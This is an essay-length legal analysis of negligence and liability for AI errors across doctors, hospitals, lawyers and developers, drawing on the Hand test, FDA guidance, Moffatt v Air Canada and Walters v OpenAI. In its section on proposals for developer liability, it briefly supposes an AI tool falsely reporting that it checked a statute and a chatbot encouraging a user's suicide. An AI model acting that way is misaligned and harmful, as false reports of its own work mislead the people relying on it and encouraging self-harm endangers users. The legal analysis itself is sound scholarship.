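Htin considers a hospital that uses AI to find tumours of a kind doctors have never seen. The doctor cannot verify the output with her own senses, so the burden of that precaution approaches infinity. In his view, the Hand test then either breaks down or excuses the doctor, however much harm the tool does.

Htin also doubts that a person can supervise a machine that is nearly always right. In 2021, the pilots of Sriwijaya Air Flight 182 failed to monitor their engine instruments for several minutes after the autothrottle malfunctioned, and could not recover from the dive that followed. Htin warns that a human supervisor can become a "liability sponge" who takes the blame for faults in the system's design.

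Htin would therefore put more of the duty on the deployer and the developer. The hospital would have to give the doctor a role she can perform. It could have her record her own reading before she sees the tool's, choose software that warns her when a patient is unlike the cases it learned from, and train her on the ways the tool fails. The developer would have to show that people can oversee its product. If the tool caused harm that nobody could explain, courts would presume the developer negligent unless it proved that it had followed a recognised risk-management standard. The hospital and the developer would both have to monitor the tool in use. Htin relies on Calabresi's idea of the cheapest cost avoider, arguing that a developer can make a tool easier to interpret for less than its users would together spend on overseeing it.

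Htin is right that a second look is useless, but Berz (2026) points out in *Medical negligence in the age of statistically superior AI* that a doctor can compare even an inscrutable conclusion with a physical examination, further imaging or laboratory tests. These comparisons check the conclusion without checking the reasoning behind it. Their cost per error found depends on whether the tool has flagged the patient or cleared her.

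Berz gives typical figures for breast screening. About 1% of the women screened have cancer, the test catches 90% of cancers, and it wrongly flags 9% of healthy women. Out of 1,000 women, ten have cancer. The test flags nine of them and 89 healthy women, and it clears the tenth woman with cancer and 901 healthy women.

Suppose an AI tool has the same error rates, and a follow-up test costs $1,000 and is always right. Testing the 98 flagged women costs $98,000 and finds nine cancers, which is worthwhile if an early diagnosis is worth more than about $11,000. Testing the 902 cleared women costs $902,000 and finds one cancer. Some people might think one early diagnosis is worth even that much, but the cost excludes the harm that extra tests do to healthy women and the delays they cause for other patients.

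The Hand test can still guide the doctor, who should follow up the flags but need not retest every woman the tool clears. She should not rely on the all-clear for a patient she knows has a lump, because that patient's chance of cancer is much higher than one in 902. These answers depend on the tool's error rates, which nobody can learn from a single scan.

### Testing the tool on past cases

A hospital can measure those rates by running the tool on old scans of patients whose later history it knows. It compares the tool's answers with what happened to the patients, so nobody has to see the pattern the tool relies on. If the test costs $50,000 and the hospital then uses the tool on 20,000 scans, the test adds $2.50 to the cost of each scan. This supports Htin's conclusion that the hospital should carry more of the duty, but for a different reason, which is that a precaution the doctor cannot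 take can be cheap for the hospital.

The number of past cases has to be large because most patients are healthy. To be 95% confident that a tool misses fewer than one cancer in ten, a hospital has to see it find 29 cancers without a miss. If 1% of patients have cancer, that takes about 2,900 scans. To be equally confident for a group that makes up 2% of patients, the hospital needs about 145,000 scans in total. A tool can therefore do well in a fairly large test and still fail a minority of patients. Berz warns that a standard of care built on average accuracy could accept worse diagnoses for people with rare conditions and for racial minorities whose scans are scarce in the training data.

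In one case, British practice already requires an extra check for patients for whom an AI tool is less reliable. DERM, which assesses skin lesions, can take a patient off the urgent care pathway with limited human input if it finds nothing of concern, and a health professional follows up with written advice. But Mills & Reeve explain that another professional has to review the case if the patient belongs to a group for which DERM is known to be less effective.

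Past cases include only the diseases that somebody eventually found, so Htin's hospital, which is looking for tumours nobody has seen before, would have to follow its patients for years to learn whether the tool was right. A tool can also do worse in a hospital than in a trial. Berz cites research in which AI models used in hospitals failed to detect up to two-thirds of critical injuries. Berz attributes such failures to models that learned from old records without a grasp of physiology and handle unusual vital signs badly.

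Software updates are also a problem, as they are for contract summaries. Htin would borrow a solution from the US Food and Drug Administration, which asks medical device manufacturers to describe in advance any changes they plan to make after approval and explain how they will validate each one.

### The American test of independent review

American law already treats medical software differently depending on whether a doctor can check its recommendations. The 21st Century Cures Act of 2016 exempts some decision-support software from regulation as a medical device. To qualify, the software must use medical information about the patient or sources such as clinical guidelines, and must not analyse medical images or signals such as heart tracings. It must also support recommendations to a health professional and let her independently review the basis for each one, so that she does not rely primarily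 on the software.

The FDA's current interpretation is in *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026), issued on 29 January to replace a version from three weeks earlier. It recommends that developers identify the patient information the software uses, explain in plain language how the method works, and describe the data behind it and the studies that tested it. It also recommends that the software flag anything missing from the patient's record. The doctor can then judge the tool's test results as well as its reasoning.

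One example in the guidance that passes the test is software that lists treatments for end-stage kidney disease, names the clinical guidelines it uses, and shows how the patient's details match their criteria. Another example, software that suggests follow-up options after a mammogram, fails. Its developer trained it on 100,000 cases from ten clinical sites, but the doctor does not know which parts of the patient's record it uses, whether the developer kept the training and test data separate, or what influenced the recommendation.

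The FDA also makes a distinction similar to the one between the discharge summary and the mammogram. It does not intend to enforce the device rules against software that turns a radiologist's written findings into a draft report, even one with a specific diagnostic recommendation, provided that a professional reviews and finalises it. If the software analyses the image itself, the rules apply. Roughly, Congress relies on the professional where she can check the output, and elsewhere the regulator can require evidence about the tool before anyone sells it.

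The boundary is less clear for generative AI. Covington's *5 Key Takeaways from FDA's Revised Clinical Decision Support (CDS) Software Guidance* (2026) notes that the agency promoted the January revision as being about AI, but the text has no rules for chatbots that advise clinicians or for AI-written referral letters. The text mentions AI only as one of the methods a developer might have to describe. The agency has previously suggested that some clinical documentation software is administrative, so a tool that drafts notes might not need to pass the test. William Lotter, a researcher quoted in AuntMinnie's *LLMs in radiology may find opening in updated FDA guidance*, expects the revision to have little effect on conventional radiology AI, because any tool that analyses images directly still counts as a medical device.

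The most disputed part of the test concerns urgent decisions. The FDA thinks that a doctor is unlikely to have time to review the basis of an urgent recommendation, and that time pressure makes automation bias worse. Cooley's *Automation Bias and Clinical Practice* (2026) objects that doctors make urgent decisions all the time, and that the agency still supports its concern with a single aeronautics paper from 2004.

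*Can incorrect artificial intelligence (AI) results impact radiologists*, a 2023 pilot study of lung cancer detection, provides more recent evidence that doctors defer to wrong advice, though it does not isolate time pressure. Radiologists missed 2.7% of abnormalities when they worked without AI, and between 20.7% and 33% when the AI wrongly reported that nothing was there. False alarms rose from 51.4% without AI to between 80.5% and 86% when the AI wrongly reported an abnormality.

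The same figures imply that radiologists still caught two-thirds to four-fifths of the abnormalities the AI had missed, far above the roughly 9% inferred from the one clinician's 38 cases. But the radiologists could see nearly all these abnormalities when they worked alone, so the result doesn't apply to patterns that no doctor can see.

### Deferring to a more accurate machine

A tool may also be more accurate than the doctor who uses it, which raises the question of whether overruling it is negligent. Froomkin and colleagues, whom Berz quotes, expect malpractice law to require machines in some areas of diagnosis once the machines are demonstrably better than doctors. Berz also describes a study of more than 40,000 diagnoses on about 2,100 realistic written cases, in which groups of AI models beat 85% of the doctors. Groups that combined doctors and AI did better still, because doctors and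 AI made different mistakes.

Berz nonetheless concludes that English law imposes no general duty to defer to a more accurate machine. A tool may outperform the average doctor but not the one treating the claimant, and it may do badly on patients like her. She would have to show that the tool's superiority was decisive in her own case, which is rarely possible. Berz adds that the Hand formula "stalls" without the data needed to estimate an individual patient's risk, and that the law cannot require what nobody can meaningfully evaluate.

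On this account, a duty can arise only when three conditions hold. Using the tool must be lawful, which requires regulatory approval and the patient's informed consent. A body such as NICE, which issues clinical guidance in England, must have endorsed the tool. And the doctor must be able to understand, in clinical terms, why the tool made its recommendation. A doctor who then declines to use the tool or follow its recommendation must explain why. She might say that the patient refused or differed from the patients it was built for, but general unease is not enough. Berz limits the argument to tools that analyse medical data, and excludes generative AI.

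The condition that the doctor must understand the recommendation is the hardest to defend. Under it, doctors would never have to follow tools that use patterns nobody can see, even though those tools may have the most to add. Doctors prescribe drugs without knowing the details of the trials, and Berz accepts that they can rely on a drug having met clear standards of safety and efficacy. The objection is that current approval of AI tools gives no comparable assurance. If so, the tools need better testing, and one that had passed trials as demanding as a drug's should not also have to be explainable.

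Explanations can still serve as a low-cost check. Some imaging tools highlight the parts of a scan that most influenced the result. According to Berz, a doctor may be liable for ordering no further test when the highlighted area has nothing to do with the suspected disease. An explanation is therefore one precaution among several, with its own cost and detection rate.

A doctor can sometimes combine her own judgment with the tool's. Suppose she misses 15 cancers in 100 and the tool misses ten. If their mistakes are independent, and she investigates whenever either reading indicates cancer, she will miss only one or two but have more false alarms. The lung cancer study suggests that the mistakes will not be independent if she sees the tool's answer first. This is a good reason for Htin's proposal that she commit to her own reading beforehand.

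Clyde & Co report an example from the UK Jurisdiction Taskforce in which a radiologist might be open to criticism for not using a system that is good at finding cancerous tumours, especially if her reasons fail the test of logic from *Bolitho*. The example concerns refusing to use the tool at all, and does not imply that a radiologist who uses it and disagrees for good clinical reasons is negligent.

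### The hospital's duty to the patient

Under the cost-based standard, a doctor who reasonably relies on a tool she cannot check isn't negligent if the tool is wrong, and Clyde & Co expect a claim based on her conduct to fail. Unfortunately, the injured patient would then have to sue someone else.

In England, the patient may be able to sue the hospital. An NHS Trust, the public body that runs a hospital, owes its patients a non-delegable duty, which means it stays responsible for their care even when someone else supplies part of it. The Taskforce gives the example of a Trust that buys a defective diagnostic tool. Mandagere (2026) explains in *You could be liable for not using AI* that the Trust cannot escape liability by blaming the developer, because diagnosis is part of the care it has undertaken to provide. Mills & Reeve note that the draft of the statement covered only vicarious liability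 and did not discuss non-delegable duties. Vicarious liability makes an employer answer for careless staff, so it does not help the patient when the only fault lies in the software.

The Trust can then try to recover the money from the developer. The Taskforce thinks a developer may owe a duty of care if it ought to have realised that its tool would probably make harmful mistakes that radiologists would struggle to spot. The same difficulty of checking that excuses the radiologist therefore helps to establish the developer's duty. This is close to Htin's conclusion, but without his presumption that the developer was negligent.

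Liability under these duties still requires someone to have been careless. Mandagere adds that a negligence claim may fail if a reasonable programmer would have found it difficult to predict how the tool would fail. If everyone took due care and the tool was one of the few that err, the patient may bear the loss.

When a hospital tests an AI tool instead of checking each output, its records become the main evidence of care. Berz cites two English cases on missing records. In *Keefe v Isle of Man Steam Packet Company* (2010), an employer had failed to carry out required noise assessments, so the court looked more favourably on the claimant's evidence and more sceptically on the employer's. In *Shawe-Lincoln v Neelakandan* (2012), the court refused to do the same over a missing call log because nobody had a duty to keep it. A hospital that should have logged a tool's outputs and did not could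 be treated like the employer in *Keefe*. The argument is stronger in the EU, where the AI Act requires deployers of high-risk systems to keep automatic logs for at least six months.

### How potential jurors judge the doctor

Doctors worry about lawsuits whatever the legal standard is. *Radiologist burnout* reports a survey of breast imaging specialists in which fear of being sued was the third most common source of stress, affecting more than 52%. It also cites a European survey in which 41% of respondents expected the radiologist to be legally responsible for harm from AI, and another 41% favoured sharing the responsibility with the manufacturer.

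In the United States, a jury may decide whether a doctor was negligent. In *When Does Physician Use of AI Increase Liability?*, Tobia, Nielsen and Stremitzer (2021) tested how potential jurors would judge doctors who use AI. They recruited a representative sample of American adults in March 2020 and analysed answers from the 1,356 who passed comprehension checks. Each participant read about a doctor treating ovarian cancer with chemotherapy. An AI system recommended either the standard dose of 900 mg or an unusual dose of 4,500 mg, and the doctor either followed the advice or gave the other dose. The patient was harmed in every version. Participants then rated, from 1 to 7, whether a reasonable doctor could have made the same decision.

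For *How Following Medical Artificial Intelligence Advice Can Mitigate Malpractice Liability* (2026), Tacconelli, Merane and colleagues repeated the experiment in 2023 and 2024 with 1,202 American adults, 1,358 German adults and 248 German doctors. They included the doctors because German courts rely heavily on court-appointed medical experts. The table gives the average ratings, with higher numbers for decisions judged more reasonable. The journal prints one of the doctors' averages as 60.07, evidently a misprint for 6.07.

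| Dose the AI advised, and what the doctor did | US adults, 2020 | US adults, 2023 | German adults | German doctors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard, followed | 5.77 | 5.45 | 5.24 | 6.03 |
| Standard, rejected | 3.87 | 4.74 | 4.73 | 5.31 |
| Unusual, followed | 5.09 | 5.16 | 4.80 | 6.07 |
| Unusual, rejected | 4.55 | 5.03 | 4.94 | 5.79 |

All four groups gave the lowest rating to the doctor who rejected standard advice and gave the unusual dose instead. But rejecting unusual advice and giving the standard dose did not protect a doctor. In the first experiment, participants rated this slightly less reasonable than following the advice, and in the second, none of the three groups rated the two choices significantly differently. Among Americans, the penalty for rejecting standard advice shrank from 1.9 points to 0.7.

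These results suggest that fear of juries is a poor reason to ignore AI. They may also encourage doctors to agree with it too readily, because the experiments measured whether the doctor followed the advice, not whether she checked it. Tobia and colleagues add that a doctor who is confident the advice will hurt her patient should still reject it, since avoiding the harm also avoids the lawsuit. Unlike the participants, real jurors would hear expert witnesses on both sides.

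Neither experiment varied what participants knew about how often the tool was wrong. Jaeger's work on the Hand formula suggests this would matter, because ordinary people gave great weight to the probability of harm. In the breast screening example, 901 of the 902 all-clears are right, so a jury that knew this might well excuse a radiologist who relied on the one that was wrong.

The error rate could also mislead a jury. A radiologist who dismissed a correct flag probably should have ordered the test, because following up every flag costs only about $11,000 for each cancer found. But about nine in ten flags are false, so her decision looks reasonable to jurors who hear only the error rate. They would also need to hear what the follow-up costs and what a missed cancer does to a patient.

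## How the law divides liability between users, deployers and developers

If a jury excuses a radiologist who relied on an AI tool's wrong all-clear, the loss stays with the patient or moves to the hospital or the company that built the tool. Clyde & Co's *The UK Jurisdictional Taskforce Legal Statement and European developments* (2026) gives a financial example, in which a retailer relies on AI and loses money. The loss could fall on the retailer, the supplier of the application, or the developer of the underlying model.

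Calabresi would place liability on the party that could have prevented the loss at the lowest cost. That is usually the lawyer when a court filing contains an invented citation, and the airline when its chatbot misstates its fares. It may be the developer when nobody else has the information needed to spot the error. Courts and legislators have reached some of these results, though seldom by comparing costs.

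### Professionals who have the sources

A lawyer who uses an AI tool can check its answers against the client's file and a legal database. She knows what the client stands to lose, and the client pays her to be right. The developer hasn't seen the file and doesn't know whether an answer will be used in a $500 dispute or a $5 million one, so only the lawyer can judge whether it deserves an hour of checking. Making the developer liable would also raise the tool's price for careful firms, as in Hay and Spier's example. There is therefore a strong case for leaving the loss with a professional who could have found the error in sources she already had.

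The case for holding a professional liable for an AI error is weak when she could not have found the error, because she had no way to avoid the loss. It is also weaker when the same error reaches thousands of professionals and the developer could correct it once for all of them.

English law can divide the loss through contributory negligence, under which a court reduces the damages of a claimant who was partly at fault. If a firm lost $100,000 through a defective tool and a court put 40% of the blame on the firm's carelessness, the firm would recover $60,000. Mishcon de Reya notes that the UK Jurisdiction Taskforce left this defence out of its draft and added it to the final statement of July 2026.

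According to Pinsent Masons' *AI developer liability for harms linked to autonomy of their systems*, the Taskforce's examples include a user who ignores a system's warnings and one who fails to step in when errors first appear. The defence can reduce damages but never eliminate them. *New tech, old law part 2* (Bishop and Richards-Gaskin, 2026) identifies two key themes in how much a court would deduct: whether the user was acting commercially, and how far she verified the output.

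Members of the public can also lose part of their damages. In an example quoted in Stevens & Bolton's *UKJT Legal Statement on liability for AI harms* (2026), an AI system suggests a driving route across soft, tidal sands. A driver who knows of the danger takes the route anyway and then claims the cost of recovering the car. Looking at the beach would have been a free and nearly perfect check on the route.

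The Taskforce's examples involve obvious carelessness, so they do not settle how much checking is enough. On the cost-based view, a court should reduce damages only when the user skipped a check that was worth its cost. A firm would keep its full claim if it skipped a $150 check of a routine contract summary that would have reduced its expected loss by $42. If courts reduced damages for every unchecked output, users would check too often to protect themselves from liability, as they do under the conditional rule that De Chiara, Manna and Singh modelled.

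Contributory negligence is gentler than that conditional rule, because a user who skips a check loses only part of her claim and the developer still pays something. But in their model, splitting a loss can also leave each side with too little reason to take care, so a court achieves little by dividing the blame equally when one party could have prevented the error for a few dollars.

### Companies that put a chatbot in front of customers

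Jake Moffatt's grandmother died in Ontario in November 2022. That day Moffatt asked the chatbot on Air Canada's website about bereavement fares. The chatbot replied that customers could claim the reduced fare after travelling, within 90 days of the date on the ticket. Moffatt bought flights from Vancouver to Toronto and back for C$1,640 and applied for a partial refund within the week. Air Canada refused because its policy did not allow claims after travel.

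In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), a small-claims case, British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal held Air Canada liable after its chatbot misstated the airline's policy to a customer. The chatbot's answer linked to the page with the correct policy, so checking would have taken one click. Air Canada argued that Moffatt could have found the right information there, and that it was not liable for what its agents, including a chatbot, told customers. Tribunal member Christopher Rivers called the second argument "a remarkable submission" and held the airline responsible for all the information on its website. He found that Air Canada had not taken reasonable care to make the chatbot accurate and awarded C$650.88 in damages, plus interest and fees.

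Under the simplest version of the Hand test, Moffatt should have clicked the link. If reading the linked page took a dollar's worth of time and was certain to reveal the mistake, it was worth doing as long as the chatbot was wrong more than about once in 650 answers. Rivers rejected that conclusion for reasons that fit a fuller version of the test.

One reason is that the check was less effective than it looked. A customer who found two contradictory statements on the same website would not know which to believe, and Rivers saw no reason why the page should seem "inherently more trustworthy" than the chatbot. Moffatt had telephoned an Air Canada representative to ask how large the discount was, and there was no evidence that the representative mentioned the rule about timing.

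The other reason concerns the airline's own duty. Feldman and Kim's example showed that the care a victim owes depends on whether the court assumes the injurer has already taken due care. If a company had tested its chatbot against its own fare rules, the chatbot would rarely give a wrong answer about them, and customers would have no reason to check. The airline could also check the answers far more cheaply. If 20,000 customers a year each spent a dollar's worth of time on the policy page, their time would be worth $20,000 in total, while an employee could compare the chatbot's answers with the policy in a day or two.

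English courts would probably reach the same result. According to A&O Shearman, the Taskforce thinks a court is likely to attribute a chatbot's statements to a business that presents the chatbot as speaking with its authority. A provider that clearly labels the output as AI-generated and unreviewed is less likely to be responsible for the statement itself, but it may still have implied something about how well it tested the tool.

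Bishop and Richards-Gaskin advise businesses to tell users that a chatbot runs on AI and may hallucinate. This is a poor remedy for questions about the company's own policy, because it leaves thousands of customers to check the chatbot's answers when the company already knows the correct ones. A warning would help more if it told customers which page was authoritative and linked to it.

A deployer's position differs when its own staff use the tool. A law firm is vicariously liable for an associate who carelessly files an AI draft but not for the tool's mistakes, because AI is not a legal person, as Stevens & Bolton explain. If the associate used the tool with due care and an error still got through, a client would need to show that the firm itself was careless, perhaps by never testing the tool, or that it had promised a particular result.

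### Developers and the cost of everyone's checks

A developer cannot read every answer its tool gives, but its design decisions determine how much it costs others to check them. It chooses whether each claim links to a source, whether the tool marks uncertain passages, and whether users can see error rates for particular tasks. In the earlier example, a firm spent $10,800 auditing 27 contract summaries to decide whether it could rely on the rest. If 100 firms each did the same audit of the same tool, they would spend more than $1 million to learn nearly the same thing, which the developer could have measured once and published.

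Despite this, the company that built the underlying model is less likely than anyone else in the chain to be liable under English negligence law. The Taskforce thinks the maker of a narrow application, such as the radiology tool discussed earlier, may owe a duty to the people it affects. But the developer of a general-purpose model will rarely be liable for harm from uses that it could not foresee or that nobody tested properly, because such a model has so many possible uses.

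That reasoning protects developers less as a kind of error becomes well known. After more than 2,000 court decisions about hallucinated material, a developer could hardly call it unforeseeable that a lawyer will ask a general chatbot for precedents and receive false ones. It would have better arguments, such as that it warned the lawyer and that she could have looked up the cases.

The Taskforce thinks an application developer that sends out updates to reduce risks is more likely to have taken on a duty of care. A&O Shearman point out that this could discourage helpful updates, but think developers would worry more about the harm and liability that might follow from leaving a known fault unfixed.

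The Taskforce is more willing to impose liability when a system acts without supervision. In a passage quoted by Pinsent Masons, it says a developer, a deployer or both are "highly likely" to be liable for harm from autonomous action, unless nobody could have foreseen that kind of act. Much depends on how much supervision there was or should have been. This is consistent with the cost-based view, because when an agent sends a payment before anyone sees it, the user has no chance to check it, and the people who designed and deployed it that way are better placed to prevent the loss.

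In England, an injured person usually has no remedy against a software developer who was not careless and with whom they have no contract. Strict product liability under the Consumer Protection Act 1987 generally covers AI only when it is part of a physical product, such as a robot. The Law Commission is reviewing the Act, including its treatment of software. Until Parliament changes it, the risk "lies where it falls", as the UK Jurisdiction Taskforce puts it in a passage quoted in Freshfields' *UKJT legal statement on liability for AI harms* (2026).

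An American court has considered a claim against the developer of a general-purpose AI system, though the claim was for defamation. In May 2023 Fred Riehl, a journalist, asked ChatGPT to summarise a real lawsuit brought by the Second Amendment Foundation, a gun-rights group. ChatGPT instead described a lawsuit that did not exist, in which the group's founder accused the radio host Mark Walters of embezzling its money. It also generated the text of a fake complaint. Walters sued OpenAI in Georgia, and in May 2025 Judge Tracie Cason ruled for OpenAI without a trial.

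Warnings and a quick check both counted in OpenAI's favour. ChatGPT had "repeatedly warned" Riehl that it could be wrong, according to the order quoted in MLex's *US judge hands win to OpenAI, finding Georgia radio host wasn't defamed* (2025). Riehl also sat on the foundation's board and knew that the lawsuit was newer than the chatbot's training data. According to *ChatGPT Defeats Defamation Lawsuit Over Hallucination*, a post on Eric Goldman's blog, he knew within 90 minutes that the accusation was false. The judge held that a reasonable reader in his position could not have taken the output as a statement of fact.

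She also found no evidence of actual malice, which an American public figure must prove to win a defamation case. Actual malice means knowing that a statement is false or recklessly disregarding whether it is. AEI, an American think tank, explains that OpenAI knew ChatGPT made mistakes, but nobody there could have known that this output was probably false. AEI welcomes the ruling because it encourages journalists to check before they publish.

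Walters (2025) argued in *Plaintiff's Brief in Opposition to Defendant's Motion for Summary Judgment* that the warnings counted against OpenAI because they proved it knew its product fabricated facts. He compared the company to a neighbourhood gossip who passes on a rumour while saying it may not be true. The comparison is fair to the extent that a warning does not protect the person the statement is about. Walters never saw the warnings and had no chance to check the accusation before Riehl read it.

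The result still makes sense on the facts, because the one reader did not believe the accusation and could quickly check it. It would be harder to defend if the reader could not. A general warning does not help anyone find the errors, so it should count for very little unless the user can look the answer up.

Moffatt could also have checked the chatbot's answer quickly but still won. The cases differ because Riehl had reasons to doubt what he read, and OpenAI had no better access to the truth about the lawsuit than he did. Air Canada, by contrast, had written the policy that its chatbot got wrong.

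### What the European Union's new rules cover

European law is stricter with developers when someone is physically hurt. The European Union's *Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2024) replaces a 1985 product liability law and treats software, including AI systems, as a product. A manufacturer must pay for damage from a defective product even if it was careful. Member states must put the Directive into national law by 9 December 2026, and it applies to products marketed from then on. If a company builds another developer's defective model into its product, both can be liable, so the Directive makes it easier to hold general-purpose developers liable than English negligence law does.

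The Directive covers only some kinds of harm, and only individuals, not companies, can claim. The European Parliament's summary lists death and personal injury, including medically recognised psychological harm, damage to property, and loss of data not used for professional purposes. The Directive excludes property used exclusively for professional purposes, and its recitals, which explain the text, exclude purely financial loss. A patient who receives ten times the right dose because of a defective tool can therefore claim, but a client who loses a lawsuit or overpays tax because of one cannot.

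The claimant normally has to prove the defect, the damage and the link between them, which is difficult with a system that even its makers cannot fully explain. The Directive therefore lets courts make some presumptions, which the developer can rebut:

- A court presumes a defect if the developer fails to disclose evidence that it has to produce, if the product breaks mandatory safety rules meant to prevent that kind of harm, or if an obvious malfunction caused the damage in ordinary use.
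- It presumes causation if the product is defective and the damage is of a kind that typically follows from the defect.
- It presumes a defect, causation or both if technical complexity makes them excessively hard to prove and the claimant shows that they are likely.

Whether anyone checked the output matters less under the Directive than in negligence. Suppose a doctor misses a tenfold dosing error in the output that she could have caught by glancing at a standard reference. Her failure does not reduce what the developer owes the patient, although national law may let the developer recover part of the money from her or the hospital. A court can reduce or refuse damages if the injured person was at fault, so a user who hurts herself by ignoring an obvious error may lose her claim.

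This protects patients well. It also means developers can rely less on doctors as a safeguard, which is sensible if automation bias makes doctors unreliable. But doctors may feel less need to check the AI's output, so the outcome depends on how readily developers recover money from careless hospitals.

The Commission also proposed an AI Liability Directive in 2022 to help people bring fault-based claims. It would have let courts presume, in some cases, that a defendant's fault had caused an AI's output, and order disclosure of evidence about high-risk systems. Since national fault rules sometimes cover financial loss, it could have helped people the product rules leave out. Ashurst notes that the EU has scrapped the proposal, so those claims now depend on ordinary national law.

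The EU's AI Act, which regulates AI before it does harm, puts duties on both deployers and developers of high-risk systems. Deployers must follow the instructions, monitor the system, keep its logs, and assign human oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority. Developers must design the system so that the people overseeing it can understand its limits, and must state its accuracy in the instructions. These duties cover almost exactly the facts a court needs to work out what a check would have cost and achieved.

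Most of these duties do not apply yet. Cooley's *Digital AI Omnibus delays key deadlines, introduces new rules* reports that an amending regulation took effect on 27 July 2026, shortly before the high-risk duties would have begun. The duties now start on 2 December 2027 for systems used in areas such as employment, education and credit assessment, and, according to the National Law Review, on 2 August 2028 for systems built into regulated products such as medical devices. The requirement for hospitals to keep an AI tool's logs for six months is among the postponed duties, so a patient injured in 2027 cannot rely on it.

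The delay also weakens the new product liability rules at first. Once the AI Act's design requirements are in force, a developer that ignores them will face a presumption that its product is defective. Until then, a claimant has to rely on other safety rules, such as those for medical devices, or on the other presumptions.

### Proposals to make developers answer for more

In *Tort Law at the Frontier of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), Ramakrishnan argues that negligence should remain the main basis for suing AI developers, but that American courts should extend it in two ways. Under the first, an injured person could get her case to a jury by showing only that a model had clearly malfunctioned, and the jury could find for her without further evidence that the developer was careless. Some American courts already allow this for defective products, and the negligence doctrine of res ipsa loquitur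 similarly lets a jury infer carelessness from the kind of accident that happened.

Ramakrishnan suggests two tests for a malfunction: whether the model did something that would be a crime or an intentional wrong if a person had done it, and whether it violated a clear expectation of safety held by users or third parties. A chatbot that encourages a user to commit suicide meets both. He argues that claimants need such tests because almost all the technical experts work for the companies or have financial and social ties to them, so claimants may struggle to find one willing to testify.

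His other extension concerns purely financial or emotional losses, for which negligence law usually gives no remedy. He rejects a general duty to avoid causing financial loss as too broad and would base a narrower duty on existing wrongs such as fraud. A developer would have to take care not to release a model that deceives people in a way that would be fraud if a human did it, at least where the victim reasonably relied on its output.

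He also considers a customer-service model that makes an offer the business never authorised. He thinks neither contract law nor agency law would clearly hold the business to it, so the customer may need a claim against the developer. *Moffatt* suggests a simpler solution, in which the customer sues the business for negligent misrepresentation and the business then pursues its supplier.

These extensions would do little about ordinary wrong answers. A tool's misreading of a statute does not resemble fraud, and a professional whom the developer has warned to check the answers has no clear expectation that every one is right. Making developers responsible for how hard their output is to check seems more promising for such errors.

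Abungu (2026) comes closest to proposing this. He argues that AI is opaque because developers choose to design it that way, often putting accuracy and efficiency ahead of interpretability. A developer whose choices made a surprising failure more likely should not escape liability just because nobody could foresee exactly how it would happen. The same argument applies to a product that hides its sources. A court could apply the Hand test to the developer by asking what it would have cost to show the sources and how much harm that would have prevented.

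A court could do harm by demanding a more interpretable tool, because such a tool may be less accurate. Some features that look helpful are not, since Kim and colleagues found that explanations made people trust right and wrong answers alike. Developers might also try to protect themselves by giving users too many links. A court can deal with these last two problems by requiring evidence that a feature makes checks easier or more successful. The possible loss of accuracy is harder to address, and is a reason to begin with simple features such as source links and dates, which need not change how the model reasons.

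Liability can also discourage developers from taking the measurements that users need. Ramakrishnan warns that a developer who investigates a product's risks creates evidence for people who later sue. For example, if a company never measures how often its tool misstates the law, plaintiffs cannot use that figure against it. He suggests that legislatures could impose extra damages on developers that cause harm and have not used independent evaluators, but doubts that any liability rule can fully remove the incentive to avoid investigating. He therefore concludes that developers need a legal duty, set in advance, to investigate their risks under independent supervision. For professional tools, that duty could include publishing error rates by task.

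### One wrong tax opinion

A tax adviser asks an AI product to draft an opinion on whether a company can sell some shares tax-free. The company relies on the opinion, sells too early and pays $200,000 in avoidable tax. The draft had a 2% chance of containing a given kind of error. All the figures are invented.

In one version, the draft states that the company must hold the shares for 12 months, but the statute requires 24. The adviser did not open the statute, although doing so costs $20 and catches 95% of such errors, which reduces the expected loss by $3,800.

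In the other version, the draft states the law correctly but overlooks an agreement in 4,000 pages of company records that disqualifies the sale. Going through the records again costs $3,000 and catches 60% of such errors. Relying on the draft without this check has an expected cost of $4,000. With the check, the expected cost is $4,600, including $1,600 for the errors it misses. Writing the opinion by hand would be no more accurate, so its expected cost is $8,000, with $4,000 for time and $4,000 for errors. Relying on the draft was therefore reasonable on the cost-based view, even though the opinion was wrong.

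The table shows who bears the $200,000 before contract terms and insurance come into it.

| Regime | Wrong holding period | Overlooked agreement |
|---|---|---|
| English negligence law | The adviser | The company, unless the court holds that every record must be checked |
| EU Product Liability Directive | Does not apply | Does not apply |
| American malpractice law | The adviser | The company, if most competent advisers would also have relied on the draft |
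| Ramakrishnan's duties | The adviser | The company, unless the tool behaved like a fraudster |
| Liability for withholding the means of checking | The adviser | The developer, if a cheap feature would have exposed the error |

The Directive does not apply because the claimant is a company and its loss is purely financial. The AI Act does not help either, even after its postponed duties begin, because its high-risk list includes certain systems that courts use but not a private adviser's research tool. A company in an EU country would sue the adviser under that country's contract or negligence law.

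In England, the company can sue the adviser over the wrong holding period for breach of contract or negligence, but it has no contract with the tool's developer. A draft of the Taskforce's statement, discussed in Pinsent Masons' *Liabilities arising from use of AI explored by UK experts*, says that a claim for purely financial loss needs a "special relationship" between the parties. A company that has never heard of the tool would struggle to show one with its developer, and the developer of the underlying general-purpose model is even more remote from the company.

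American law gives a similar result. The professional malpractice exception lets the company recover a financial loss from its adviser, but not usually from a software company. Under Ramakrishnan's proposal, the developer might be liable if the tool had falsely reported opening the current statute, because a person who knowingly did the same would be committing fraud. But the adviser could have opened the statute for $20, so a court might well find that relying on the report was unreasonable.

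A developer's duty to provide the means of checking changes the result only for the overlooked agreement. Suppose the product could list the records it had treated as irrelevant, and an adviser could review them for $300 and catch 60% of errors. The total expected cost of an opinion would fall from $4,000 to $1,900. If the feature cost $500,000 to build and customers wrote 5,000 opinions in its first year, it would add $100 to the cost of each opinion and save $2,100. A developer that left it out would therefore fail the Hand test. If the developer included it, an adviser who ignored the list would be negligent instead.

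### Contract terms and insurance

Contracts can override most of these results, and the Taskforce expects them to be the main way that companies in the supply chain divide liability. These contracts contain warranties (promises about quality), indemnities (promises to cover someone else's loss) and limits on what a party has to pay. A&O Shearman note that the ordinary controls on contracts still apply. In English law, for instance, a business that uses its standard terms to exclude liability for financial loss caused by its carelessness has to show that the term is reasonable.

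Suppose the overlooked agreement was the developer's fault, and the adviser had promised her client that the opinion would be correct. She pays the company $200,000 and sues the developer. The court finds her a quarter to blame and awards her $150,000, but the product's terms limit the developer's liability to a year's subscription of $6,000. If the limit is reasonable, she bears $194,000 of a loss that the developer could have prevented most cheaply. The developer also has much less reason to build the $500,000 feature.

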